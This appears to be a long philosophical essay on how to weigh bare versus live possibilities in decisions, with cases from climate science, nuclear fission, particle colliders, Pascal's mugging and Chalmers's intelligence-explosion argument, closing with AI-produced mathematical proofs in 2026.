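Philosophers of climate science have had to decide which possibilities deserve attention, because people rely on the answer when they build sea walls. Climate models simplify the world heavily and often give different results. In one group of simulations that Joe Roussos discusses in his chapter for Knuuttila and colleagues, the change in average Mediterranean rainfall ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that such results can't supply probabilities and should count only as possibilities. Dethier (2023) rejects this view in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*. Even if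 he is right, its supporters' attempts to say which possibilities matter are useful beyond climate science.

Betz calls a claim about the future possible if it is consistent with everything we know. The possibility is verified once somebody has shown that consistency, and falsified once what we know shows the claim to be false. It is unverified if somebody has put it forward but nobody has yet done either. These terms can mislead, as Betz acknowledges in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, also from 2016. Verifying the possibility of a two-metre rise in sea level means showing that the rise is consistent with what we know, not that it will happen.

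Verification is still demanding. One way is to derive the claim from known truths, since whatever follows from them must be consistent with them. Running a simulation is not enough, because the equations, starting conditions and all other settings would together have to be consistent with current science, and modellers know that some of their assumptions are false. Betz concludes that climate, energy and economic models mostly fail to verify the scenarios they produce.

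He is equally critical of people who ignore possibilities that nobody has verified. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range of future sea levels entirely on simulations that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. Readers could easily have concluded that a larger rise was impossible, when it was only unverified.

Joel Katzav asks for something different. On his definition, a state of affairs is a real possibility if and only if two conditions hold:

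- nobody knows that it does not obtain
- it is compatible with "the basic way things are" in its domain, meaning the circumstances there together with the laws or mechanisms

Katzav uses "compatible" to mean that something like those circumstances, together with something like those laws or mechanisms, would bring the thing about. This is a much stronger condition than the absence of contradiction. To show that a thing is a real possibility in his sense, one has to say how it would come about.

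He tests the idea on a dispute about Antarctica. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice on land. If the shelves broke up, they would expose tall ice cliffs, which might collapse and expose further cliffs behind them, and the retreat could sustain itself. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard simulated this process and concluded that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The highest estimate without cliff collapse was 0.45 metres. They described their results as possible "envelopes of behaviour", not predictions.

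Katzav observes that if "possible" meant only "not known to be false", DeConto and Pollard would have had nothing to prove, because nobody had ruled out the runaway. They and their critics evidently thought otherwise. The 2016 simulations assumed that cliffs more than about 90 metres high would collapse. In 2019 Fiona Clerc and colleagues replied that the height at which cliffs fail depends on how quickly the supporting shelf disappears. They estimated from the break-up of the Larsen B shelf that this takes days to weeks, and at that speed only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would fail. Nobody had refuted the runaway, but the case for it as a real possibility had become weaker. A review in 2020 called its existence controversial.

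The Antarctic case also causes trouble for Betz, because nobody can check a claim against everything known. Computers are not yet powerful enough to work out everything that scientists' combined knowledge of ice, ocean and air implies. Katzav therefore requires only that a claim be consistent with knowledge that is at least approximately right about the basic way things are. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav still prefers this reading to its rivals. Its weak point is the word "approximately", because a loose interpretation lets any crude model produce real possibilities and a strict one brings back Betz's problem. Practising scientists seem to interpret it fairly strictly. In 1980 John Imbrie and John Z. Imbrie published a two-equation model of the ice ages in which the present cooling trend continued for another 23,000 years. The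 model left out changes in carbon dioxide, and they reported what it implied without saying that the real climate could behave that way.

Roussos describes another strict approach, the "storyline" method, used by researchers who study single disasters. They take the weather pattern behind a drought or storm as given and ask how a warmer sea and atmosphere would have made it worse. The link between warming and the energy in a storm is well established in theory and observation, whereas changes in wind patterns are much less certain. By building on the part they understand, the researchers hope to identify more than "mere" possibilities.

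### Four tests for a live possibility

Betz and Katzav wrote mainly about climate, and neither offers a checklist for a technology that nobody has built. The list below is this report's own, and combines their demands with Norton's call for positive evidence and van Inwagen's call for detail.

1. No known law of nature forbids the thing.
2. Someone has described a mechanism that would bring it about, and experiments have shown that the parts of the mechanism work.
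3. People can measure the conditions that the mechanism needs, and the measured values lie near the threshold at which it would start.
4. People have observed early stages of the process.

The test of laws is the easiest to pass, and the teapot passes it. Most imaginary machines, including Fludd's, fail the mechanism test, which requires working parts because a description alone can hide an impossible step. Measured conditions matter because a sound mechanism may need a temperature, a pressure or a number of neutrons that is far out of reach. Observation of early stages is the most persuasive test but also the easiest to misapply, since an early stage of one process can look much like the whole of another. People who observe growth still have to check whether the conditions for further growth hold.

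All four are matters of degree. Nine parts of a mechanism may work while the tenth is untried, and there is no agreed standard for how close to a threshold counts as "near". One could reasonably call the Antarctic runaway half live. It passes the test of laws and does moderately well on mechanism, since tall cliffs do collapse, but it does badly on conditions as long as scientists can't agree whether the critical height is 90 metres or 540.

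A possibility that fails some of the tests is bare for now. Calling it impossible would be a mistake, one that was also easy to make with the 2001 sea-level range. The tests are meant for things that have never happened. Asteroids have struck before, and the craters are better evidence than any mechanism, even though an asteroid may give no early warning.

### The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

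In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told the British Association that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of a way to use atomic energy that same afternoon, 12 September, at a London street corner.

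His idea used the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. Suppose some element gives off two neutrons and some energy whenever it absorbs one. The two neutrons hit two more nuclei and produce four, the four produce eight, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the process would have split roughly a kilogram of a heavy element.

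By 1933, physicists knew from the masses of atoms and Einstein's equation of mass and energy that nuclei store enormous amounts of energy, and no law of physics prevented a chain reaction from releasing it. Rutherford claimed only that this wasn't technically feasible at the time, and he was right. Szilard was also right that there might be a way to do it.

Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved as his mechanism required. He patented the idea in Britain and had the patent made secret, then spent years on candidates such as beryllium and indium, without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty that it might as well let the patent go. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann sent off a paper reporting barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the barium was there because the uranium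 nucleus had split in two.

In early 1939, physicists knew that fission released energy, but a chain reaction also needed spare neutrons, which nobody had yet seen. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi for his opinion at the time. Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi did not think 10 percent was remote. Fermi's answer was reasonable given that one part of the mechanism was still unproved, but he gave the number only after some questioning.

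By March 1939 teams in Paris and New York had detected the neutrons that the mechanism required. The Paris team, under Frédéric Joliot, soon published a count of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. That was too high, since the modern figure is about 2.5, but both numbers are well above one.

Releasing more than one neutron per fission was not enough to meet the conditions, because many neutrons escape or end up in nuclei that don't split. The reaction grows only if k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, is above 1. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In September 1941 Fermi's group at Columbia University measured a stack of graphite and uranium oxide and calculated that k would be 0.87 even if the stack were infinitely large. With that value, one starting neutron leads to 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ..., or about 7.7 neutrons in all, before the chain ends.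 Purer materials could reduce the shortfall, and in July 1942 a better stack gave 1.007. The chain reaction therefore passed the test of conditions by September 1941 if 0.87 counts as near 1, and clearly passed it by July 1942.

Early stages had appeared before that. *what was done in physics today* (2014), a blog on the history of physics, dates Szilard and Fermi's discovery of neutron multiplication in uranium to 1939. The effect was faint, with only a few more neutrons coming out than had gone in. The evidence became strong in November 1942, when the group built a much larger pile under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. The neutron count rose with each layer of graphite and uranium, and Fermi could predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. It did so on 2 December, at half a watt.

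The American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept "worked the first time it was tried". That is generous, since beryllium and indium had both failed and earlier stacks had fallen short. For more than five years, the chain reaction was known only to be consistent with the laws of physics, and a careful person would have called it a bare possibility, as Szilard himself nearly did. After fission was discovered in an experiment unrelated to his plans, the remaining steps took less than four years.

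### A possibility that stayed bare

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. A safety group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that no consistent physical theory allows such black holes both to survive and to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but finds a gap in this argument, which refutes only the versions of the danger that someone has thought of. By his standards, some form of the disaster remains unfalsified.

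The fear of black holes made by a collider does badly on all the tests except perhaps the test of laws. With gravity as we know it, making a black hole would take about a million billion times the collider's energy. The collider could therefore make one only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at tiny distances. The black holes would also have to survive, though most physicists expect they would evaporate, and then absorb matter fast enough to be dangerous. No experiment has shown that any of these conditions holds. Nobody can say how close the collider is to the threshold for making black holes, because the threshold depends on the size of the undiscovered dimensions. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. The collider has run for well over a decade, and physicists who searched its data for microscopic black holes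 found none.

Szilard's chain reaction also had an unproved part in 1933, so the difference was smaller then than it looks in hindsight. But he needed only one discovery, and he could look for it by testing the elements one at a time.

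## What a bare possibility is worth in a decision

Someone can agree with Floridi that ultraintelligence is improbable and still think he is wrong to tell people they can ignore it, because so much is at stake. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, although most houses never burn down.

### Small chances of enormous losses

The argument usually rests on expected value. One multiplies how good or bad each outcome is by its probability, then adds up the results. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, so preventing it would be worth as much as saving 8,000 people who would otherwise certainly die.

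*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle of this kind for AI, on which a bigger possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. It compares the AI case with that of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died. Nobody had run large statistical trials, so any probability had to come from the engineers' judgement. But Boisjoly had more than a bare possibility, because engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The case therefore supports taking a warning seriously on less evidence, but not on a bare possibility alone.

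The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a problem he called Pascal's Mugging, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward the next day. He claims magical powers that let him grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal would then give up one happy day for an expected 100. He finds no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

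Pascal could try to escape by choosing a lower probability, but the mugger can always raise his offer. Yudkowsky explains that this is hard to prevent because the usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable as its shortest description gets longer, and a short description can specify a gigantic number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. Each extra arrow adds one character to the description and raises the stakes far more than it lowers the probability.

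Any disaster that someone can describe therefore qualifies if it is terrible enough. Floridi made the same point with his example of a wooden stake for vampires, though a vampire that kills one person at a time is a smaller threat than the mugger's.

Hiller and Hasan (2023) suggest in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if there are many symmetrical possibilities. For example, someone he has never thought of might give him a vast reward for keeping his wallet. He overlooks such rewards because nobody is in front of him offering them. Yudkowsky had already doubted that possibilities like these cancel exactly. When the stakes are enormous but finite, even the slightest difference between two tiny probabilities determines the choice. The problem can also arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for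 a pint and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity.

Many people who worry about AI also reject the mugger's reasoning. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of them, thinks it is a fallacy and tells people concerned about human extinction not to argue from tiny probabilities. According to an Effective Altruism Forum entry, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, people misapply the label to any case with high stakes, whatever its probability. The entry compares work on such risks to voting. One vote has very little chance of deciding a national election, but people can estimate that chance from polls and past results, whereas Pascal had nothing to estimate his from. A small probability can reasonably guide a decision only if it is based on evidence rather than made up on the spot.

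*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That may be true, but anyone who answers this way is no longer defending a bare possibility and needs to give Floridi reasons for the higher probability.

### Hansson's mere possibility arguments

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied this kind of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). He defines a "mere possibility argument" as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. In the negative version, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B is something good, such as a cure for heart disease, so people should do A.

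Hansson doesn't think such arguments are always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. The visitor should listen, even though he has no reason to think it is. The example is persuasive partly because he loses nothing by stopping, and partly because everybody knows what a loaded pistol does, so the only doubt is whether this one is loaded. With ultraintelligence, people disagree about the mechanism itself, and stopping AI research would mean giving up a great deal.

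There is no limit to the number of mere possibility arguments. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. People who act on the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned are therefore relying on a small and often biased sample. Hansson proposes two tests to correct for this.

His test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite outcome, B′, that A could also bring about. B′ defeats the original argument if it is at least as plausible and as important as B. For example, tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ might prove poisonous after many years, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. If nobody knows more than that, the possibility of poisoning is no reason to stop the research.

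The test of alternative causes is whether the feared outcome is just as possible without A. Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but the same is true of almost any useful invention, including whatever governments would fund instead.

An argument against AI research fails the first test if it relies on bare possibility alone. An ultraintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. It could also save humanity from an otherwise fatal plague or asteroid, and Good thought human survival depended on building one early. If we know only that both outcomes are logically possible, they cancel out. An argument that governments should hurry to build the machine fails for the same reason. Evidence that the machine would be hard to control, for instance, could favor one side, but that would be a positive reason rather than a bare possibility.

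Extinction is permanent, whereas people who delay building the machine could still build it later. This is a reasonable case for delay when waiting sacrifices little. But the argument from bare possibility still fails, because the plague could come during the delay.

The argument does better on the test of alternative causes, at least for humanity as a whole, because nobody will build an ultraintelligent machine without AI research. It is weaker for a single laboratory, since a competitor might build the machine anyway.

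Fifteen years later, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson used a scare from 1969 to show how science can dispose of such arguments. Some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, "polywater", and a letter in *Nature* warned that it could turn all the ordinary water on Earth into polywater and end life. Its supposed properties were chemically very implausible, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. He made a similar point about the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Studies found no more autism among vaccinated children, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. A connection remains a bare possibility, but so does the vaccine protecting against autism.

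### How much evidence precaution needs

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That version doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to justify such measures.

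If a bare possibility of harm is enough to rule out an action, the precautionary principle undermines itself. It forbids a new drug because the drug could have lethal side effects, but it also forbids banning the drug because a ban could lead to the deaths of patients whom the drug would have saved. Clarke (2009) discusses this paradox in connection with new technologies, including AI.

In 2002 a European Union court ruled that regulators could act on a risk before it was proved, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It upheld a ban on feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to farm animals, although nobody had proved that the practice led to resistant infections in people. Similarly, John Weckert and James Moor would apply the precautionary principle to nanotechnology only when a threat is credible.

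The philosopher Rebecca Roache objects that this makes the precautionary principle less cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which people should prepare for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. Her objection succeeds if "credible" means "fairly probable", but it is weaker if the word means "backed by evidence", because good evidence can support a low probability. For example, astronomers can say that a large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth next year, and their evidence for that small risk is good enough to justify a telescope.

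### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thinks speculation about future technology does harm even before anyone acts on it. His paper *If and Then* (2007) describes statements that begin with a technology that might one day exist and end with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, people have forgotten the "if". In his clearest example, it is fair to say that if doctors could abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, though nobody has shown that the treatment is possible.

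Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people waste it when they direct it at futures that are not credible. He contrasts such futures with global warming, where people argued about what to do only after they were satisfied that the trend was real or at least highly plausible.

Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away seemed "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compares this to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists can't give absolute proofs. He is right that uncertainty about a claim doesn't make it as likely as its opposite. But Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility. His forecast looks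 much better now than it did in 2007, though because of what engineers have built since, not because of the inference that Nordmann criticised.

Nordmann's judgement of what was incredible was not always reliable. He mocked a workshop's projection for devices that let paralysed people spell out words through electrodes. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters a minute, and the workshop suggested that it might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation, so the projection was too optimistic, but not by much. Nordmann also denied that the trend led towards reading thoughts, and he may still be right about that, because the implants pick up signals for moving the mouth and throat.

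In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, Roache argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, because people have to think about a technology before it arrives if they want to influence it. She thinks that how speculative a topic is matters less than how much good comes from attending to it. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she says that some very unlikely events are so bad that preparing for them brings the best net benefits. Her example is the lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider because of an extremely slim chance that it would destroy the Earth.

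The collider example supports both sides. Hansson answers that the evidence from cosmic rays was enough to dismiss the fear. But physicists had to take the fear seriously long enough to work that out. Their analysis cost very little compared with the collider, and it gave people a better reason for confidence than the fact that the idea sounded absurd.

### When the verdict itself may be wrong

The argument from high stakes is harder to dismiss when it starts from human error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calls a disaster very unlikely gives its probability on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one has to include the chance that it isn't:

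P(event) = P(event given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. This correction matters mostly for very low estimates and would barely change a risk of 10%.

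Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

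Particle physics has a closer example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The argument did contain a mistake. It took the survival of planets and stars as evidence that such disasters were rare, but even if they were common, anyone doing the calculation would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, the risk came out even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was true even though the argument for it was unsound.

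The same reasoning counts against absurdly small probabilities, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Floridi calls ultraintelligence "utterly implausible" without giving a number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he means one chance in a million this century. Suppose also that his argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, which is not harsh, given that his forecast about the Turing test failed within three years. Finally, suppose that the chance of ultraintelligence is 5% if the argument is unsound. All three numbers are invented. The sum is

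0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0050009

or about one in 200. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that Floridi is wrong. Even if he had said "impossible", with a probability of zero, the answer would still be 0.005.

The result depends heavily on the other two inputs, as a few more invented numbers show:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of ultraintelligence if it is unsound | Overall chance |
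|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 5% | About 1 in 200 |
| 30% | 20% | About 1 in 17 |

So the formula is a good objection to extreme confidence but a poor way to find out how likely ultraintelligence is. People disagree mostly about the second column, the probability they would give if they had never heard Floridi's argument. The formula also counts against extreme confidence on the other side. Someone whose argument makes them 99.9% sure of an intelligence explosion, but who allows a 10% chance that the argument is unsound and a 5% chance of an explosion if it is, should be only about 90% sure.

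Expected-value reasoning can also make absurd ideas look respectable when its inputs are unsupported. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the case against vampires is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a vampire will kill you unless you carry a wooden stake. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so removing the resulting one-in-a-million risk of death is worth more than $10. A stake costs less than that, so by this reasoning you should buy one. But nothing supports the second "one in a thousand", which looks cautious only because people hesitate to write down smaller numbers.

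Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks balance. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects, which also applies to the stake, since it might provoke a vampire that would have left you alone. The risks stop balancing only if somebody describes a mechanism that makes one outcome more likely than its opposite.

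### Looking into it and acting on it

A bare possibility can therefore justify a modest inquiry, particularly one that could settle the question, as inquiry did for polywater. Finding out whether the oceans are safe is worth a few months of chemists' work, even without a probability that they aren't. Action that requires large sacrifices needs positive grounds. A government that halted all AI research, or spent a tenth of its budget on being the first to build an ultraintelligent machine, would be giving up large and fairly certain benefits. It couldn't use bare possibilities to choose between these policies, because they support both.

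Floridi and Nordmann could object that there are endless possibilities to investigate, and that each study uses resources, lends some credibility to its subject and creates experts with an interest in continuing. Precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. Hansson recalls that biologists suspended certain experiments with modified DNA in July 1974, met the following February and agreed to resume under safeguards. The pause was short and sensible, but decades later some activists still described genetic modification as a largely unknown danger. These are good reasons to limit the resources an inquiry may use and to accept a negative answer, but weaker reasons never to begin, since people need some investigation to tell a foolish fear from a sound one.

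The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that it is hard to ignore tiny probabilities consistently. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit can swap it for a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger. That looks like a good trade. Each further trade multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the benefit by a thousand. After about 1,375 trades, the chance of getting anything is one in a million. Anyone who refuses to end up there has to say which trade was bad, although each looks as good as the one before. This is a serious problem for every theory of rational choice, but it concerns gambles with known probabilities, so it doesn't help anyone decide what probability to give a story with no evidence behind it.

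A more practical worry is that inquiry may take too long. If machines began to improve themselves quickly, good evidence might arrive too late to use, and a rule of acting only on positive grounds would then fail when it mattered most. It can therefore make sense to prepare early, for instance by deciding in advance which measurements would trigger which restrictions. But anyone who wants sacrifices now for this reason is claiming that self-improvement could go faster than people could study it and respond. That is more than a bare possibility, and they need an argument for how it would happen.

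## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The most careful attempt at such an argument comes from David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers rebuilt Good's few sentences as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "singularity" for what Good called an intelligence explosion, and he distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

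- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone, lies somewhere between AI+ and AI++. The argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
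3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Chalmers chose long periods so that the argument wouldn't depend on a bold forecast. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a loss of interest or a legal ban. Inability doesn't count, so if nobody can work out how to build AI+, the second premise is false. If inability counted as a defeater, Chalmers would be claiming only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

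So the argument is mainly about what people and machines will be able to build. It becomes a forecast only with the added assumption that nothing will stop them. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that they will be unwilling to go ahead or will be deliberately prevented. Cadets and staff he spoke to at the West Point military academy agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

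### Machines that match people

One of Chalmers's two arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to do the same, and much faster.

The argument's weak point is that intelligence may have evolved by luck, perhaps on one planet in a trillion, after a long series of accidents that no engineer could repeat. People can't rule this out by pointing to their own intelligence, because any species that wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve must already have evolved it. The physicists who took the survival of planets as evidence that a particle collider in New York was safe made the same mistake.

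The other argument starts from the brain, which seems to be a machine in the sense that its parts obey physical laws. If people learn to simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation will behave roughly as a person does, and anything that behaves that way counts as AI in Chalmers's sense.

Several philosophers have denied that a computer could do this. J. R. Lucas appealed in 1961 to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought a human mathematician could see that this statement is true, and so could do something no rule-following machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose later proposed that brains use quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules.

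Chalmers thinks all three are mistaken, but he also points out that his argument doesn't require a conventional computer. If brains depend on unusual quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. If skill comes from something less like following rules, such as a network of simple units that adjust their connections, engineers can build that too, and today's neural networks are roughly that. The reply works, but it defends artificial intelligence in general and concedes, for the sake of argument, that ordinary chips may not be enough.

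John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980, when he argued that a computer could behave like a person without having a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. The man's replies could be perfect even though he understood none of them. Chalmers disagrees with Searle, but in the argument for an intelligence explosion he measures intelligence by behaviour, as Good did.

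That leaves people who think something non-physical, which nobody could copy, helps steer the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

Together, the two arguments make a strong case that human-level machines are physically possible, but a much weaker case that they are technically feasible. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and simulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram.

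Engineers took neither route. Chalmers had also listed machine learning as a possible path, but he judged that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His two arguments have become less important with the large neural networks of the 2020s, because people can now compare machines with humans directly. The leading models do better than an average adult at mathematics, programming and translation, but they still rely on people to set goals and check results. Whether they count as AI in his sense depends on how one weighs the tasks. But machines already do a wide range of intellectual work, so the feasibility of automating that work is no longer in question.

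### Machines that surpass people

A method that produces human-level intelligence might not be able to produce anything more intelligent. Human reproduction is an example, since getting better at it doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original, though it could run faster. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He argues that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all extendible, and that even an emulated brain would help researchers find an extendible method.

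Neural network training has been extendible so far, since more computing power and better algorithms have kept producing more capable models. It was reasonable to doubt how far this could go, because a model first learns by predicting what people have written, and a perfect imitator might never write anything better than people do. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit, because a model rewarded by an automatic check can find answers that no human has found.

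Chalmers argued in 2010 that it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit of possible intelligence with human beings. He had no more direct evidence then, but much better evidence came from mathematics in 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000 to the model, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a full proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative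 of the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

The full Riemann hypothesis was settled six weeks later. It concerns the zeta function, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected with the prime numbers in 1859 (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). According to the hypothesis, all the zeros of this function, apart from some easily listed ones, have a real part of exactly one half. This limits how irregularly the primes can occur.

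On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, as Williams notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

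AI progress in mathematics was sudden. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high-school students. By December 2026, as djbinder notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, so the machines are not just finding counterexamples while people do the proofs.

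So a machine already surpasses the best humans in at least one intellectual activity. Mathematics is also a better test than chess, because a proof may need ideas from anywhere in the subject. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field. He recognised it in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different.

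Good's definition, however, covers all intellectual activities, and mathematics is unusual among them because a program can check with certainty, and with very little computation, whether a model's proof is correct. Developers can therefore let the model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that pass. No program today can check whether a contract will survive a dispute in ten years' time, or whether a peace plan will hold.

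Finding proofs is only part of mathematics, and people chose the problems that OpenAI posed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together. The paper adds that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof. Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

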